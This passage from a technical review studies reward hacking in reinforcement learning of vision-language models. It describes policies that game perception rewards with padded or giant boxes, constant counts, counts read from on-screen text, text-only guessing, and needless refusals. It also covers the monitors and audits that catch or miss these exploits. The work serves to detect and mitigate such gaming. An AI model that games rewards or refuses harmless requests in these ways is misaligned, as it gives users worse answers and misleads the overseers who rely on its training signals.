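The correction can change the results substantially. On two visual benchmarks, BLINK and the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, a small model kept 83% and 85% of its accuracy without images. After the correction, these shares fell to 27% and 66%.

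Repeated attempts help separate shortcuts from luck. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), GPT-6 Astra passed 53.6% of 522 visual tasks with the images and videos and 6.6% without them. Without them, it passed 67 tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 4 all three times.

An untrained model can also miss patterns it would learn in training. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) therefore trains a text-only model on some of a benchmark's questions and tests it on the rest. Training raised the model's blind score by 17.9 points on one benchmark with template-based questions and by 13.1 on another.

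*MIRAGE* (2026) removes every question that any tested model answers correctly without the image. This can also remove good multiple-choice questions. If eight models guess independently among four options, at least one is right 90% of the time.

Swapping the image avoids the problem of lucky guesses. Ye and colleagues made pairs of images that share a question but differ in one visual fact, so the correct answers differ. A model earns credit only if it gets both right. A model that ignores the image and always gives its most likely answer will answer both the same way and score 0. To test dog counting, a designer could pair the original scene with a copy that contains a second dog.

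Another test replaces the training images with plain grey ones. Ye and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on geometry questions with either the real diagrams or grey images, and tested both versions with the real diagrams. Accuracy rose by 23.8 points after training with real diagrams and by 12.5 after training with grey images. In a 7-billion-parameter model, training with grey images produced 78% of the gain from training with real diagrams. Learning to write readable answers does not explain the gains from grey images, because they made up a similar share of the smaller model's improvement on questions where its answers had been readable from the start.

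The researchers then designed a task in which the text contains almost no clues to the answer. The model has to find a point in a plot from a description such as "the lowest point" and read off one of its coordinates. Accuracy on new plots rose from 42.5% to 74.0% in 30 steps with real images, but it hardly rose with grey ones.

### Signals during training

Several measurements besides the reward help to tell better perception from exploitation, but each has gaps:

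| Signal | Can reveal | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Log of predicted area ÷ true area | Padded, giant or tiny boxes | Boxes of the right size in the wrong place |
| Predicted boxes ÷ true boxes | Long lists, repeated boxes, omissions | A false box that makes up for a missing one |
| Share of empty answers | A policy that has stopped drawing boxes | Careless boxes |
| Output length | Long lists and endless repetition | Short exploits, such as a constant count |
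| Spread of predicted counts ÷ spread of true counts | Typical counts given for every image | Counts read from on-screen text |
| Share of answers that stay the same when the image changes | Guessing from the text | Shortcuts that use the image |

The logarithm gives enlargement and shrinkage by the same factor scores of equal size and opposite sign, so a box with twice the true area scores +0.69 and one with half the area scores −0.69. A 20-pixel margin gives +0.67 for the cup but only +0.19 for the dog, so it helps to plot small and large objects separately. The calculation should also include boxes that fail the IoU threshold, because leaving them out would hide the giant ones.

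Counting repeated boxes separately from boxes for absent categories would show which loophole a policy is using, which the VLM-R1 experiments did not establish. The share of empty answers also needs to be measured separately for images with and without a target, since an empty answer is correct when there is no target. For predicted counts, correlation with the true counts matters as well as spread, because a policy can produce a realistic range of numbers but assign them to the wrong images.

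Some exploits appear only in the wording of the answers. A text search can find references to on-screen counters, as in *PushupBench* (2026), or vague ranges like those a judge accepted in the GLM pilot runs. Language models can also check the training outputs. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), general-purpose coding agents often detected a text model's reward hacking but dated its start too early or too late.

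The timing of checks matters because a model's behaviour can change quickly during training. Xu observed a jump in answers unaffected by shuffled video frames that took only about eight steps, so a check every 50 steps could have missed the transition. Xu then penalized this behaviour in the reward, so the measurement was no longer an independent check on whether the model was using the video.

### A second metric with different flaws

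A metric from outside the reward is useful only if it does not share the reward's weaknesses. If a policy trains on single-image mAP, single-image AP at an IoU of 0.5 will not reveal the same long lists of predictions, but F1 or LRP error would. For a coverage reward, IoU is a better check, and Chen and colleagues used it in their audit of MedForge.

A separate perception test can reveal a loss that benchmark accuracy hides. Ye and colleagues trained a model on geometry questions for 400 steps in two runs, both with real images throughout. Benchmark accuracy rose from 17.5% to 43.6% in one run and 45.3% in the other. But on paired images that tested whether the model could find a named point and read its coordinate, accuracy fell from 45.5% to 40.7% and 41.3%.

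The reward can also stop rising while the model is still improving. In the experiment with described points, the reward exceeded 0.97 by step 13, but accuracy on denser plots kept increasing until step 75.

### Reward hacking across model sizes

The most systematic comparison of rewards, model sizes and algorithms comes from Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters, starting from versions already trained by imitation. In the main task, the model receives an image and a request, and should help with harmless requests and refuse risky ones. A smaller set of experiments uses questions about charts.

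They compared three kinds of reward:

- The outcome-only reward checks whether the model refused and whether the request's risk label called for that.
- The answer-aware reward also gives credit for words shared with a reference answer.
- The evidence-aware reward adds credit for describing what the image shows. One version looks for keywords from a prepared list, and another asks a much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, whether the image supports the answer.

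The same 235-billion-parameter model served as the oracle, the stand-in for ground truth in the evaluation. It labeled an answer as hacking if, for example, the answer refused needlessly or ignored the image. The hacking rate is the share of the trained model's answers with this label. The newly rewarded failure rate is the same share among only the requests where the training reward scores the trained model's answer above the imitation-trained model's answer.

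Here is an example with ten requests:

| Requests | New answer's reward | Old answer | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | higher | good | hacking |
| 1 | higher | hacking | hacking |
| 2 | higher | good | good |
| 1 | not higher | hacking | hacking |
| 4 | not higher | good | good |

Four of the ten new answers are hacking, so the hacking rate is 40%. Of the five with a higher reward, three are hacking, so the newly rewarded failure rate is 60%. When the second rate is higher than the first, increases in reward are concentrated on bad answers. Yao and colleagues found this gap at both 2 and 32 billion parameters, with the outcome-only and the answer-aware reward, and conclude that training actively creates failures. But the newly rewarded failure rate does not take into account whether the old answer was good, and for one of the three failures in the example, the old answer was also bad.

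These are the hacking rates on 320 clearly harmless or risky requests:

| Parameters | Outcome only | Answer-aware | Evidence-aware, keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Larger models exploited the rewards less, but using a larger model did not make up for a poor reward. With the outcome-only reward, the oracle still scored 54.9% of the 32-billion-parameter model's answers below the model's answers from before reinforcement learning, compared with 26.4% with the answer-aware reward.

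More than half of the answers became worse, which is odd because only 18.3% were hacking. The penalty of 0.01 per word in all the rewards may be part of the reason. If every answer in a group makes the right decision, their outcome-only rewards differ mainly because of length, and GRPO's rescaling magnifies the difference. The answers could then become shorter and less helpful without counting as hacking, though no experiment isolates the effect of this penalty.

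Adding ambiguous requests raised the smallest model's hacking rate under the outcome-only reward from 42.6% to 48.1%. Testing a blind baseline, a policy that ignores the image, could have revealed this risk before training. Refusing earns more than answering on every risky or ambiguous request, and these make up 505 of the 906 training examples in this version, so a blind policy does better by always refusing. In the version without ambiguous requests, answering earns more on 415 of 649 examples.

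Adding keyword checks of visual evidence gave worse results than answer checks alone at every size, though the differences were small, between 7 and 11 answers out of 320. A model can satisfy the keyword checks by mentioning objects without using them in its answer.

With the large model's judgement in place of the keyword check, hacking on chart questions fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues conclude that the verifier's reliability determines whether visual evidence helps. However, they tested the keyword check on the safety task and the judge on charts, which weakens the comparison. The judge was also the same model as the oracle, so the policy may partly have learned to produce outputs that this model scores highly.

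The comparison of algorithms used an artificial reward of 5 for one exact refusal sentence, 1 for similar wording and −1 for anything else. Hacking rates were 48% to 53% for GRPO and 67% to 68% for RLOO, which compares each answer with the mean of the others but does not rescale the difference. The rate for DAPO, a GRPO variant with different clipping, fell from 67.2% at 2 billion parameters to 45.5% at 8 billion.

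Yao and colleagues recommend GRPO when a reward may be unreliable, because its rescaling dampens extreme rewards. This recommendation may not apply to box rewards, because many perception exploits earn only a small bonus, which the same rescaling can amplify. If one answer in a group of eight earns 5 and the others earn −1, its advantage is 2.65 under GRPO and 6 under RLOO. If it earns only 0.02 more than seven otherwise equal answers, its advantage is still 2.65 under GRPO but 0.02 under RLOO.

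None of these experiments involved boxes or object detection, and the oracle was itself a model, so the percentages do not carry over to perception rewards. A developer can still apply the method to them by comparing the trained model with its starting version on every image and using annotated boxes, rather than a judge, to check whether the answers that gained reward lost accuracy on a second metric.

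### Error rates and audits

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a checker's errors are random, training improves the model if the checker accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, and makes it worse if the reverse is true. The difference between these two acceptance rates also scales the training signal in the survey by Gupta and Joshi.

The rule can fail when a policy learns to produce the errors that the checker accepts. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with a checker that also accepted near misses, much as an IoU threshold does. After about 50 steps, the checker accepted nearly every wrong answer the models gave, and accuracy levelled off lower than with an exact checker. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the true value led to worse results, even though it made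 fewer errors at the start. A low initial error rate is therefore weak evidence that a reward is safe.

Averages can also hide where the errors are. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a study of automated program tests, found that overall results looked harmless even though close to half of the reward given in error went to programs with real bugs, concentrated in certain tasks. This is a reason to break down results for perception rewards by category, object size and dataset.

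Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that monitoring training records cannot always reveal whether a checker has accepted wrong answers. If the checker gives the same rewards in a case where all accepted answers are correct and a case where some are wrong, the training records look the same. No program can then tell the two cases apart without further information about correctness.

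Box annotations often contain information that the reward doesn't use. For example, even when the reward measures only coverage, a monitor can compare the size of the predicted box with the size of the annotated one. But if the annotators missed an object, such as a second cup, the monitor can't detect the omission from the annotations, and someone has to look at the image.

In an experiment by Moya and colleagues, a small language model had to replace a series of digits, but the checker examined only the last two. The prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. After GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of the answers, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers then audited a random quarter of the accepted answers during training and adjusted the updates to make the wrong ones less likely. This raised the share of correct answers to 95.2%, compared with 97.2% when they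 audited every accepted answer. Partial audits probably worked so well because the wrong answers had a common source, the hint.

Egashira and colleagues tried a simpler method, replacing the faulty checker with a correct one at regular intervals. Using the correct checker every tenth step mostly restored accuracy where it had levelled off. Where training had caused a collapse, they needed the correct checker every second step.

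A person can audit a perception reward by checking high-scoring answers against their images. A small random sample easily misses rare exploits. If 1% of high-scoring answers use an exploit, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of them, and reducing that chance to 5% takes a sample of about 300.
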